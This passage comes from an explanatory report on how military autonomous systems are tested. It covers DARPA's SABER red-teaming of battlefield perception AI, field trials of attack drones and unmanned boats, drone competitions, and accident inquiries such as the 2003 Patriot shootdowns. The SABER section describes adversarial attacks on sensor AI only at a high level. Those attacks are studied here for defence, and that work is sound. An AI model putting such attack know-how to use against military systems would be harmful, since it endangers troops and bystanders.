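
E = 1 / (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 2.5

This 25 per cent improvement meets the target for the third experiment, but the team has not found a more damaging weakness. A cheaper attack still matters because an enemy could use it more often. However, average speed is a poor measure of safety, because an attack that made the vehicle overlook a person in its path might not slow it at all.

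The programme's scope is narrow. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it covers small models that interpret sensor data and excludes generative AI. The red team can assume that the vehicles and drones work alone, not in swarms. It may hack a system to reach the AI, but not to take over the steering directly. The team will share its findings with the developers, but the programme doesn't include making their systems more robust.

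These limits keep the experiments manageable, but a real enemy would not follow them. Even if the patrol boat passed such a test, an intruder might take control of its steering through an ordinary software flaw. Finding that flaw would require a separate cybersecurity test.

DARPA does not appear to have published any findings from SABER by early December 2026, as the work began only recently. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the exercise with the ground vehicle would run from about June 2026 to February 2027.

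Outsiders may not learn much even then, because people who attend the exercises need Secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. SIGNAL Media lists the Pentagon's operational test office among SABER's partners, so the results could still influence weapons testing, although that office now has far fewer staff to apply them.

### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose a red team attacks the patrol boat fifty times and never succeeds. Fifty successful patrols picked at random would show about 94 per cent reliability, but a red team chooses attacks it expects to work, using the skills and time it has. The team's fifty failures are useful evidence about those attacks, but they don't tell us how likely an enemy with a year to prepare would be to fail too.

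Two red teams working separately can provide a rough warning about what remains. If the first finds 8 weaknesses, the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The teams have found 10 different weaknesses between them, so about two may remain. If they had only one in common, the estimated total would be 48, and the Navy should worry that most were still undiscovered. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also gives no estimate if the teams have no findings in common.

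A red team can differ from the real enemy even when it uses the enemy's equipment. The Defense Science Board warns that a red team may imitate its own side's way of thinking instead of the enemy's. Its historical examples include mock raids that the British flew in the summer of 1945 against a captured German air-defence system in Denmark, to find out how well their electronic countermeasures had worked. The British learned a good deal, although no German fighters took part and most of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked that system during the war.

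A red team that finds nothing should report what it tried, how long it had, what it knew about the target and which attacks the rules excluded. For example, the Navy might learn that six people without access to a patrol boat's software failed to mislead the boat during one week of clear weather. It could then decide whether to pay for a second team with more time and a copy of the software, as an enemy would have after capturing a boat.

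## What do field trials and competitions reveal?

Field events expose a system to real weather, radio noise, traffic and tired people, so they can reveal faults missing from its hazard log. In American trials in 2025, attack drones failed to find their targets under jamming, a group of unmanned boats stopped at sea, one boat capsized the vessel towing it, and two others collided. Such events are better at revealing that a system fails than at explaining why, and the public often learns about the failures only from leaked videos and anonymous officials. The Pentagon published more about its 2026 drone competitions, but mostly rankings, which are weak evidence of how the winners would perform in a war.

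### What a demonstration leaves open

In April 2025 the Navy office that buys unmanned boats posted on LinkedIn about a successful demonstration of software for boats made by BlackSea Technologies. According to Reuters, it called the event "a major step forward". Two months later, a boat of the same make capsized a support boat. The demonstration only had to show that the software could work. Other kinds of field event have different aims:

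| Event | Purpose | How organisers judge it | Who usually sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show that a system can do something | Whether it did so, often in conditions they chose | Invited guests, and the public if it goes well |
| Experiment | Find out what happens, including what goes wrong | Measurements and observers' notes, with no pass mark | The project team and the companies |
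| Purchasing competition | Decide what to buy | Each system's rank against its rivals | The buyer sees the data, and the public may see a ranking |
| Formal test | Find out whether a system meets its requirements or works in its mission | Criteria fixed in advance | Officials who decide on production and, for major programmes, Congress |

If ten drones attack ten targets each and the best drone hits four, it wins a competition but would fail a formal test that required eight hits.

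Many events are both experiments and showcases. Reuters describes the July 2025 boat trial as an event to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, while a Pentagon spokesperson called the trials part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Staff at such events may disagree about how much to write down about a crash, because it provides useful experimental data but is embarrassing in a showcase.

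### Jamming attack drones in Alaska

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, spent four days testing long-range attack drones near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. The drones had to find a target, track it and hit it with some accuracy while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) is an eyewitness account of the testing.

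Two American companies took part in the trial for a project called Artemis. AV, formerly AeroVironment, brought Red Dragon, which takes off from a rail and can navigate without satellites. Dragoon brought Sender, which takes off vertically. Two Ukrainian companies also had contracts, but they were flying their drones at home, and one had already met its test requirements.

On the second day, the Red Dragon drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. On another run, the Sender drone flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Neither performed well under jamming, although both were getting closer to their targets by the end.

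Trent Emeneker, the DIU official in charge, said this was not what he had hoped to see. But he would not name a cause before engineers had analysed the data, because jamming and software bugs can affect each other. A drone that misses during jamming may have lost track of its position or lost its link to the operator, or it may have a camera fault that would make it miss even without jamming. To separate these causes, testers could fly the same course without jamming, then jam only the link, then only the navigation, and then both. That takes many flights, and each miss can destroy a drone. DIU does not appear to have published the number of runs or hits.

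The trial exposed these problems at a good time, since the Pentagon had bought only prototypes. AV had launched Red Dragon a month earlier as a drone designed for mass production, but DIU had not found a service willing to take the project over. A company that met its contract's requirements would get a "success memo", which lets any military office that wants the drone move quickly to a production contract. That office should ask for the jamming data as well as the memo.

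Companies have few chances to find such faults themselves. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms can't access test ranges with realistic field conditions. Some may first encounter serious jamming at a government trial or in a war.

### May 2025: boats dead in the water

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 unmanned boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews worked overnight to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

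The Journal saw a routine follow-up report on the exercise, and Anduril has acknowledged that a software fault forced crews to tow "several" boats, so the basic facts do not depend on anonymous sources. The Navy says it handled the exercise safely.

Four sailors warned in the follow-up report of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and of misguidance by Anduril's representatives. They wrote that unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Journal noted that such comments are unusual in this kind of report. The warning is useful evidence because the sailors wrote it as part of their normal duties, soon after the exercise, but their wording is too broad for outsiders to tell which violations they meant.

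This was a software and integration failure. Idling is a reasonable response for one boat with a fault in open water, but a group of idle boats at night is a hazard to other vessels. A hazard analysis could have identified that danger if it had covered all the boats stopping together. Launching three boats, then ten, then thirty might also have exposed the fault when fewer boats would have needed towing.

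### June 2025: the boat under tow

At about 3:28 p.m. on June 23, an unmanned boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor, California. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the incident. A Navy spokesperson said the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy did not say whether a person or a malfunction had caused the command, and would not confirm the type of boat.

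Four anonymous sources gave Reuters some of the missing details about the accident, which involved a BlackSea boat. One person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a much fuller explanation in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral and its autonomy was off. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode.

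Once that mode was on, the software steered to keep the boat at least 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while a rope tied it to another boat. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swerved across the bow of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, it turned back and headed quickly towards the overturned vessel. The captain of another towboat steered between the two, and a third towboat pulled the man from the water. The whole incident lasted about three minutes.

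The dock operator's message, which Manson calls a "fat-finger mistake", was only part of the problem. One wrong message could remove an important safeguard, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the GARC. The 80-metre rule, which presumably existed to prevent collisions, then made the boat dangerous, much like the software in the patrol boat example that registers a tow as drift and applies thrust. Because the accident combined an error in human-machine interaction with an integration failure, a system-theoretic analysis that included the towboat was probably the best way to foresee it on paper. Testers could also have tied a GARC to a pier, disconnected its throttle and sent it every command available to the dock operator.

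After the accident, the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons. But the button does not change how the 80-metre rule would operate if autonomy came on during a tow for some other reason.

### July 2025: one boat hits another

During a test off California the next month, one unmanned boat stalled. As officials tried to fix the software, a second boat struck its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and checked them against the landscape and the second boat's shape and identification, GARC-096. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as probably a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic. The GARC hit a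 wave just before the impact and appeared to stay on course afterwards.

The video is good evidence of the collision, but the public explanation of its cause comes from anonymous sources. The person who blamed software and human error for the towing accident also blamed them for the collision. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, and no official finding appears to have followed.

The stall was probably a software and integration failure, but the GARC's failure to avoid the Corsair is harder to classify. Its sensors may have missed the Corsair, its software may have ignored the boat because it predicted the boat would keep moving, or someone may have turned collision avoidance off. Each cause would need a different repair. One boat in a group will eventually stop without warning, so testers could have staged this situation at low speed with an inflatable target.

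According to two of Reuters' sources, DIU then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. But BlackSea was already producing dozens of GARCs a month and had delivered more than 100. The U.S. Navy's web page *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), updated that August, still described the Navy as "experimenting" with them. Any design fault that the trials revealed could therefore already be present in many boats.

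The consequences of an accidental command have also grown. Manson writes that in mid-2025 the people behind the Pentagon's Replicator project, which included the GARCs, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire exercise a year later.

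### Is frequent failure a good sign?

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Anduril Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes both crashes, based on an Air Force test summary. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million worth of Altius drones.

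Anduril had already had trouble in Ukraine, where it sent about 40 Ghost drones, which look like miniature helicopters, early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian jamming. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and interference with satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril later acknowledged that both Ghost and Altius had struggled there at first. It delivered an improved model, Ghost X, in December 2023, but in January 2025 one spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany.

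The evidence on Altius drones in Ukraine is mixed. Two sources told Reuters that Anduril sent about 100 in 2023. Britain later arranged delivery of more, and its Defence Ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces won't comment on how well the drones work.

Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's reply, "we do fail … a lot". Anduril says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that failures are an essential part of progress. Its spokesperson also called the crashes "isolated examples". Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check because the company has not said how many tests fail. It told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but not how those flights ended.

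Anduril is right that engineers learn from failures, and a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. But a failure is only useful if someone records it, shares it with the people who need to know and corrects it before troops depend on the system. Anduril's known failures meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Failure | Who recorded it | How outsiders learned of it | Correction |
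|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost under jamming in Ukraine | Not clear, though soldiers were frustrated | Anonymous accounts, then the company | New model, after soldiers already had the first |
| Ghost X crash in Germany, January 2025 | Someone filmed it | An Instagram post | Anduril says it fixed a rotor problem and the exercise continued |
| Boats idling, May 2025 | Navy personnel, in a follow-up report | The Wall Street Journal, six months later | Anduril says it fixed the software before testing resumed |
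| Altius crashes, November 2025 | The Air Force, in a test summary | Reuters | No cause confirmed in public |

Anduril has described finding and fixing a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. The drone flew successfully two days later. It isn't clear whether the fault was related to either crash.

Outsiders learned of most of these failures from a leak or a journalist. Anduril may still have reported them privately to customers such as the Air Force, but other drone makers are unlikely to learn from a fault that only one supplier and one customer know about. After the towing accident, which involved a competitor's software, rival companies did begin sharing lessons. The record outside the programme was still poor. *Incident 1561* (2026), a public AI Incident Database entry on the accident, dates from a year later and doesn't mention the dock operator's mistake.

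Anduril's argument is hardest to defend for the original Ghost, because soldiers at war discovered the drone's weakness to jamming. The company could fairly answer that an imperfect drone was better than none in the first year of an invasion, and that it had engineers alongside the users. It also endorses the view that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That makes sense if the missing 15 percent is comfort or speed, but less sense if it is resistance to jamming, which an enemy can exploit on every flight.

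The Army's experience with Ghost X somewhat supports Anduril's approach. An Army spokesperson said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but needed better power management in extreme cold. A specific limit like this is more useful to users than a general statement that testing involves failure.

### The Drone Dominance Gauntlet

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme buys cheap one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The organisers let military operators, not company pilots, fly most of the scored missions, and made the second round considerably harder than the first:

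| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Fort Benning, Georgia, February to March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
| Entrants | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 designs |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operator training | Two hours | Four days planned |
| Long-range mission | 10 km | Up to 20 km planned |
| Targets | Fixed | Fixed and moving planned |
| Top scorer | Skycutter | Perennial Autonomy at long range, Neros at close quarters |
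| Drones ordered | 22,320 | About 60,000 planned |

In the first round, operators flew drones to a net 10 kilometres away, or through an urban area and one room deep into a building. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* says the score, out of 100, combined results from both missions with the operators' opinions and each company's estimated production capacity. Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's Skyfall, scored 99.3, ahead of Neros on 87.5. Eleven companies won orders.

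Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that about 60 operators took part. After each mission, they answered questions such as "Would you take this drone to battle?" Travis Metz, who leads the programme, said the answers correlated with every other measure. This may be because operators are good judges of a drone, or because one lucky hit improved their opinion of everything else about it.

Operators' opinions can also show what distances and hit rates don't measure. Some drones that could have done the job in theory did badly because their controls or instructions were confusing. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes officials warning that a powerful drone that is difficult to use could score below a simpler one. They also called the ranking a "snapshot", not a list of the best drones in America.

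A snapshot can still decide large orders. Six of the eleven winners scored between 70.0 and 72.9, and each design made only about 31 flights on average. If a drone succeeds on 70 per cent of its flights in the long run, the standard error of its measured success rate over 31 flights is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 31) ≈ 0.08

About three points separate these six companies, much less than an error of eight percentage points, so luck may well have affected their order. This comparison is only a rough guide because the total score is not a simple success rate. Ukrainian Defense Drones scored 72.9 points and won an order for 2,000 drones, while Ascent AeroSystems scored 70.1 and won an order for 1,600.

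Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports that 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event for the second round, held in Michigan in June. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, each remaining company then had to deliver 120 drones two weeks before the main event or face disqualification. This is a useful check because a small workshop can build twenty good drones by hand but not thousands.

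Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports DIU's comparison of the two rounds. All 11 designs tested at long range in Gauntlet II reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones in Gauntlet I had reached 10 kilometres. The drones probably improved, but the qualifying event had already removed weaker designs, and companies could enter short-range drones in the close-quarters contest alone. If the 24 per cent refers to designs, only about six reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet I, yet 11 companies won orders.

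Rank also determined order sizes in the second round. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, which also came third at long range, and 8,000 from Perennial.

### What the scores leave out

The first round included no planned radio jamming. DroneXL (2026) lists jamming and the loss of satellite navigation among the additions for the second. Pine trees at Fort Benning happened to weaken the radio signals, which helped drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable. Skycutter's winning drone used such a cable, so jamming might not have changed who came first, but it could easily have changed the order of the other entrants.

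*Gauntlet Phase II*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes plans for continuous electronic warfare at Gauntlet II, day and night and in all weather. Metz also promised a red team that would jam the drones throughout. But Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, the official in charge of the test design, took questions that spring about limits on jamming at American ranges. Organisers have to coordinate each use with civil aviation and communications regulators, and the programme had no quick solution. It is therefore unclear how close the jamming at Fort Carson came to conditions in Ukraine. Perennial says that its drones proved reliable "under heavily contested conditions", but the company is selling them. DIU does not appear to have published hit rates with and without jamming.

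An event that lasts a few weeks also covers a narrow range of weather. Trials in Georgia in February and Colorado in late summer provide no evidence of how systems perform in an Arctic winter, where batteries lose power quickly, or in salt spray on a ship. Metz acknowledged that weather and differences between operators had affected the first results. More flights at the same place and time of year would not show how the systems perform in other conditions. The second round averaged about 81 flights per design. Even if all had succeeded, they would have shown only about 96 per cent reliability in the conditions at Fort Carson.

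Even a drone that flies only once needs to be durable, because before that flight it may spend a year in a crate and a week in a truck, and the soldier carrying it may fall into a ditch. A competition with newly delivered drones can't show whether their batteries and connectors will survive this. Metz said that packaging, charging and repair in the field would count for more in the second round, which would partly address this problem.

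The drones that troops receive may also differ from the ones that operators scored. The first round allowed some Chinese components, but the Pentagon banned Chinese motors and batteries from the second. Replacing both changes how far a drone flies and how it behaves in the cold, so its earlier results are weaker evidence about the new version.

The best evidence on durability would come from military units that use the first batch, but deliveries were slow. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) found that the eleven companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones by August 25, and that only three had finished. The likely cause was a shortage of parts made outside China. The programme's website listed every drone delivered by Skycutter, the top scorer, as "pending inspection", which could mean faulty components or slow paperwork.

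Three weeks later the Pentagon announced plans for a second, larger order of about 60,000 more drones, so units had little time to report on the first ones. Before releasing later orders, the Pentagon could ask soldiers to take a few hundred drones from storage and fly them in rain, cold and heavy jamming.

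## What do accident investigations reveal?

Investigators of military accidents often find that somebody already knew about the fault. Before Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, training exercises had shown many times that American forces struggled to identify their own side electronically. Engineers had already seen chafed wires in the type of fuel control unit that probably brought down a Reaper drone in August 2025. Outsiders tend to learn about these faults late because the inquiry meant to prevent a repeat is confidential, and the separate public inquiry can take a year or more.

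### Two inquiries into one crash

Suppose the harbour patrol boat runs down a fishing boat after its operator presses "pause". The operator might admit to skipping the manual's page on that command, but probably not to someone collecting evidence for a disciplinary hearing. The American armed forces can therefore hold two separate inquiries after a serious accident.

The only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent another accident. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and Kirtland Air Force Base explains that nobody may release the protected material to the public or use it to discipline anyone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the U.S. Air Force also relies on non-disclosure agreements. The Air Force's *PSI Cover Sheet* (2023) for these protected reports warns that unauthorised disclosure can lead to dismissal or criminal prosecution.

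A legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and disciplinary action, and can end in a public report. The U.S. Air Force gives this job to an accident investigation board. Witnesses may testify under oath and have a lawyer, according to the Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), an instruction on taking part in civil inquiries. Federal law prevents courts from treating the board's opinion about the cause as evidence, but lawyers can use the facts the board collects.

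The case for secrecy is that people would otherwise hold back. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* predicts that without it, witnesses would stop giving full statements and investigators would weaken their recommendations. This is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than any measurement of candour.

The public does not see the investigators' reasoning or the fixes they propose. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil crashes, publishes the causes it finds and the corrective action it proposes, as the U.S. Air Force instruction notes. The comparison is slightly unfair because the board can compel witnesses to testify, so it relies less on promises of confidentiality. But the armed forces could publish more of their recommendations without revealing what any witness said. After the towing accident off California in June 2025, the public learned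 the safety investigation's main finding from a journalist's book.

### How bad does an accident have to be?

The Pentagon grades each mishap by its worst injury or its total cost, whichever gives the higher class. These cost thresholds took effect in October 2019:

| Class | Injury | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
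| C | At least one day away from work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | A lesser injury that still needs recording | $25,000 to $60,000 |

Hazard analysts use different dollar thresholds from those used to classify mishaps. The loss of a $5 million unmanned boat would be a Class A mishap, the most serious class, but the hazard that caused it would be in the second-highest severity category in MIL-STD-882E.

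Grading accidents by outcome also makes the grade depend heavily on luck. The unmanned boat that capsized its towboat could easily have killed the captain. When nobody is hurt, an accident like that gets a high class only if the damage is expensive. A navy that closely studied only its Class A mishaps would learn more from a costly engine fire than from a near-fatal accident with a cheap boat.

### Patriot, 2003

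Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, has a crew at its controls, but its software classifies objects on the radar, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stop it. The public record of its failures in the invasion of Iraq is unusually full.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and its rules handled ambiguous cases badly, so crews were initially told not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control each step, so the Army used automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War and trusted it afterwards.

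On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen. Two days later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery, but no one was hurt.

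After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby to allow a second check before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode this caused the system to fire. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

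As with the patrol boat's "pause" button, the order had a different effect from the one the officer expected. The standby rule, itself a safety measure, gave the word "ready" a consequence that the officer had either never learned or forgotten.

The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. But if the nine real missiles and the two friendly aircraft made up all of Patriot's targets, as Hawley counts them, the share of engagements that hit a friend was:

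2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent

Both figures are correct, because when nearly every aircraft in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots. A crew who knew only that the software seldom misclassified an aircraft would have trusted its alarms far too much.

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. The electronic system that queries aircraft for their identity performed very poorly. Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust largely automatic software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The full report is classified, and according to the public summary, investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

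### What people knew before the war

Several warnings predate the shootdowns:

| Warning | Where it came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly identification often fails | Many training exercises | No robust repair |
| Patriot can mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Operational testing | No correction, and no mention in operators' training |
| Near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode | Anecdotal reports from the 1991 war | The Army relied on automatic mode more |
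| Crews will trust the automation too much | A paper that Hawley wrote in 1992 | System and training developers did not act on it |

The test finding is the strongest of these, because it described the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Hawley's paper is weaker evidence because it was unpublished at the time and the account is his own, although he reports that a member of the Army's investigating team said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He claims only that people in his profession can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

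The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was harder to foresee. It arose when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, an interaction that *Machine Failing* treats as relatively unpredictable. But a designer could have asked what the system would do with a false track from any source without knowing about this interaction.

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for the third shortfall was more operator control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, and the Army had cut crews' training and experience after 1991. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The two positions are compatible, but Hawley's is the more useful warning for anyone designing a new weapon, because a crew with one minute, a failed identification signal and little contact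 with headquarters cannot do much with a veto.

### A Reaper in the desert

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed on August 6, 2026, shows that a published inquiry can explain a lot about an accident even without the wreckage. On August 31, 2025, an MQ-9A Reaper had been flying for about 19 hours and was returning to its base in the Middle East or a neighbouring region when its engine lost fuel. The aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine twice, and the crew in South Dakota tried twice more, once beyond what their checklist required. The crew then glided the aircraft to a forced landing, and American forces destroyed what remained. The loss was $23.6 million.

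Investigators had to work from flight data, which showed that the fuel flow had jumped and then fallen. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced this pattern in its laboratory by suddenly closing a fuel shutoff valve. The company also knew of earlier cases in which a sensor wire had chafed inside the fuel control unit. Honeywell, which had serviced the engine, had once seen a wire short and spark while testing such a unit. The board concluded that a chafed wire had probably sent a stray voltage to the valve and closed it.

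This fault could have been found before the crash. Honeywell had inspected the engine in April 2025 and fitted an overhauled control unit, but its standard inspection does not include removing the unit's top cover. Unlike most military aircraft, the Reaper does not need a check flight after an engine change, and this one crashed on its first flight with the replacement engine. A check flight of an hour or two would probably have missed the fault, because the engine ran normally for more than 18 hours. Removing the cover seems more likely to reveal it.

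The evidence is limited because nobody examined the suspect wire and the company that built the aircraft did much of the analysis. The board lists three human factors as relevant, including inadequate planning or briefing, but gives only their general definitions, and elsewhere it finds no evidence that planning contributed. It recommends no repairs, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors now open the cover.

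Publication was also slow. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that nobody had publicly reported the crash until the Air Force released the report in August, nearly a year later. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) came out almost two years after another Reaper crashed in Japan in August 2023.

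### The YFQ-42A and "failing forward"

On April 6, 2026, a prototype unmanned fighter, the YFQ-42A, crashed in the California desert shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. An autopilot that calculates control movements from a model of the aircraft may move the controls too much or too little if either figure is wrong.

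The public learned the cause much sooner than with the Reaper, but received far less evidence for it:

| | YFQ-42A | MQ-9A Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Test flight | Operational mission |
| Time until the cause was public | 45 days | 353 days |
| Who investigated | The Air Force and the manufacturer together | An Air Force board that used the manufacturer's analysis |
| Published evidence | A sentence in a company statement | A report with flight data and maintenance history |
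| Published repair | New autopilot software | None |

*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the aircraft's autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvres. It had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard autopilot. Even 43 flights without a failure would have shown only about 93 per cent reliability. General Atomics president David Alexander said, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick."

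Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, says in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach" of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He is right that an empty prototype in a desert is a good place to find an autopilot fault, because the loss would have been much worse with a manned fighter flying alongside.

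But Helfrich could have said the same after almost any crash that hurt nobody. To justify the approach, the Air Force would have to show that cheaper work on the ground could not have found the fault. Weight and balance have been a concern since the beginning of aviation, and testers can vary both in a simulator. Neither the Air Force nor General Atomics appears to have said whether somebody loaded a wrong number, a formula was faulty or the software mishandled fuel burning off, though the difference matters.

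The company and the Air Force also had reasons to want a short pause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the company had already built several of the aircraft in low-rate production, and that the Air Force planned to choose between it and a rival by the end of September. According to the article, the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" software that decides on manoeuvres, so fixing one is no evidence about the other.

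### Blaming the operator

After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called it hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew they had hit an aircraft.

Investigators understandably concentrate on operators, who acted minutes before the crash, are easy to find and are subject to military discipline. The engineer who designed the display may have left the company a decade earlier. *Machine Failing* notes that the official report on USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, refers to the captain more than 70 times in its 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. A word count is a crude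 measure, and the captain did give the order to fire, but leaving out the developer entirely is hard to defend.

Accidents usually result from both poor design and human error. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew. Civil investigators found that the touch-screen steering controls had made the crew's errors more likely, and that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued. Buttons that look too much alike have also caused drone crashes.

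Headlines can simplify the findings further. The Air Force used the neutral title *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* for its report on a Reaper that crashed on take-off in Africa in February 2024. An Air Force safety site ran the same text under the headline *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*. The board that investigated the August 2025 Reaper crash found that the crew had followed their procedures and traced the cause to a part.

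Figures on the causes of drone accidents are old and depend on how investigators classify the accidents. The Pentagon's 2003 reliability study attributed about 17 per cent of unmanned aircraft mishaps to human error, compared with roughly 85 per cent for manned aircraft. The share was lower for drones because the engines and flight controls on early models failed so often, so it is not evidence that drone crews were more careful.

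*Machine Failing* also cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions at the concept stage. The figure is a share of decisions, not accidents, and does not separate drones from other aircraft. It suggests that an inquiry limited to the day of the crash will miss most of the decisions that affected safety.

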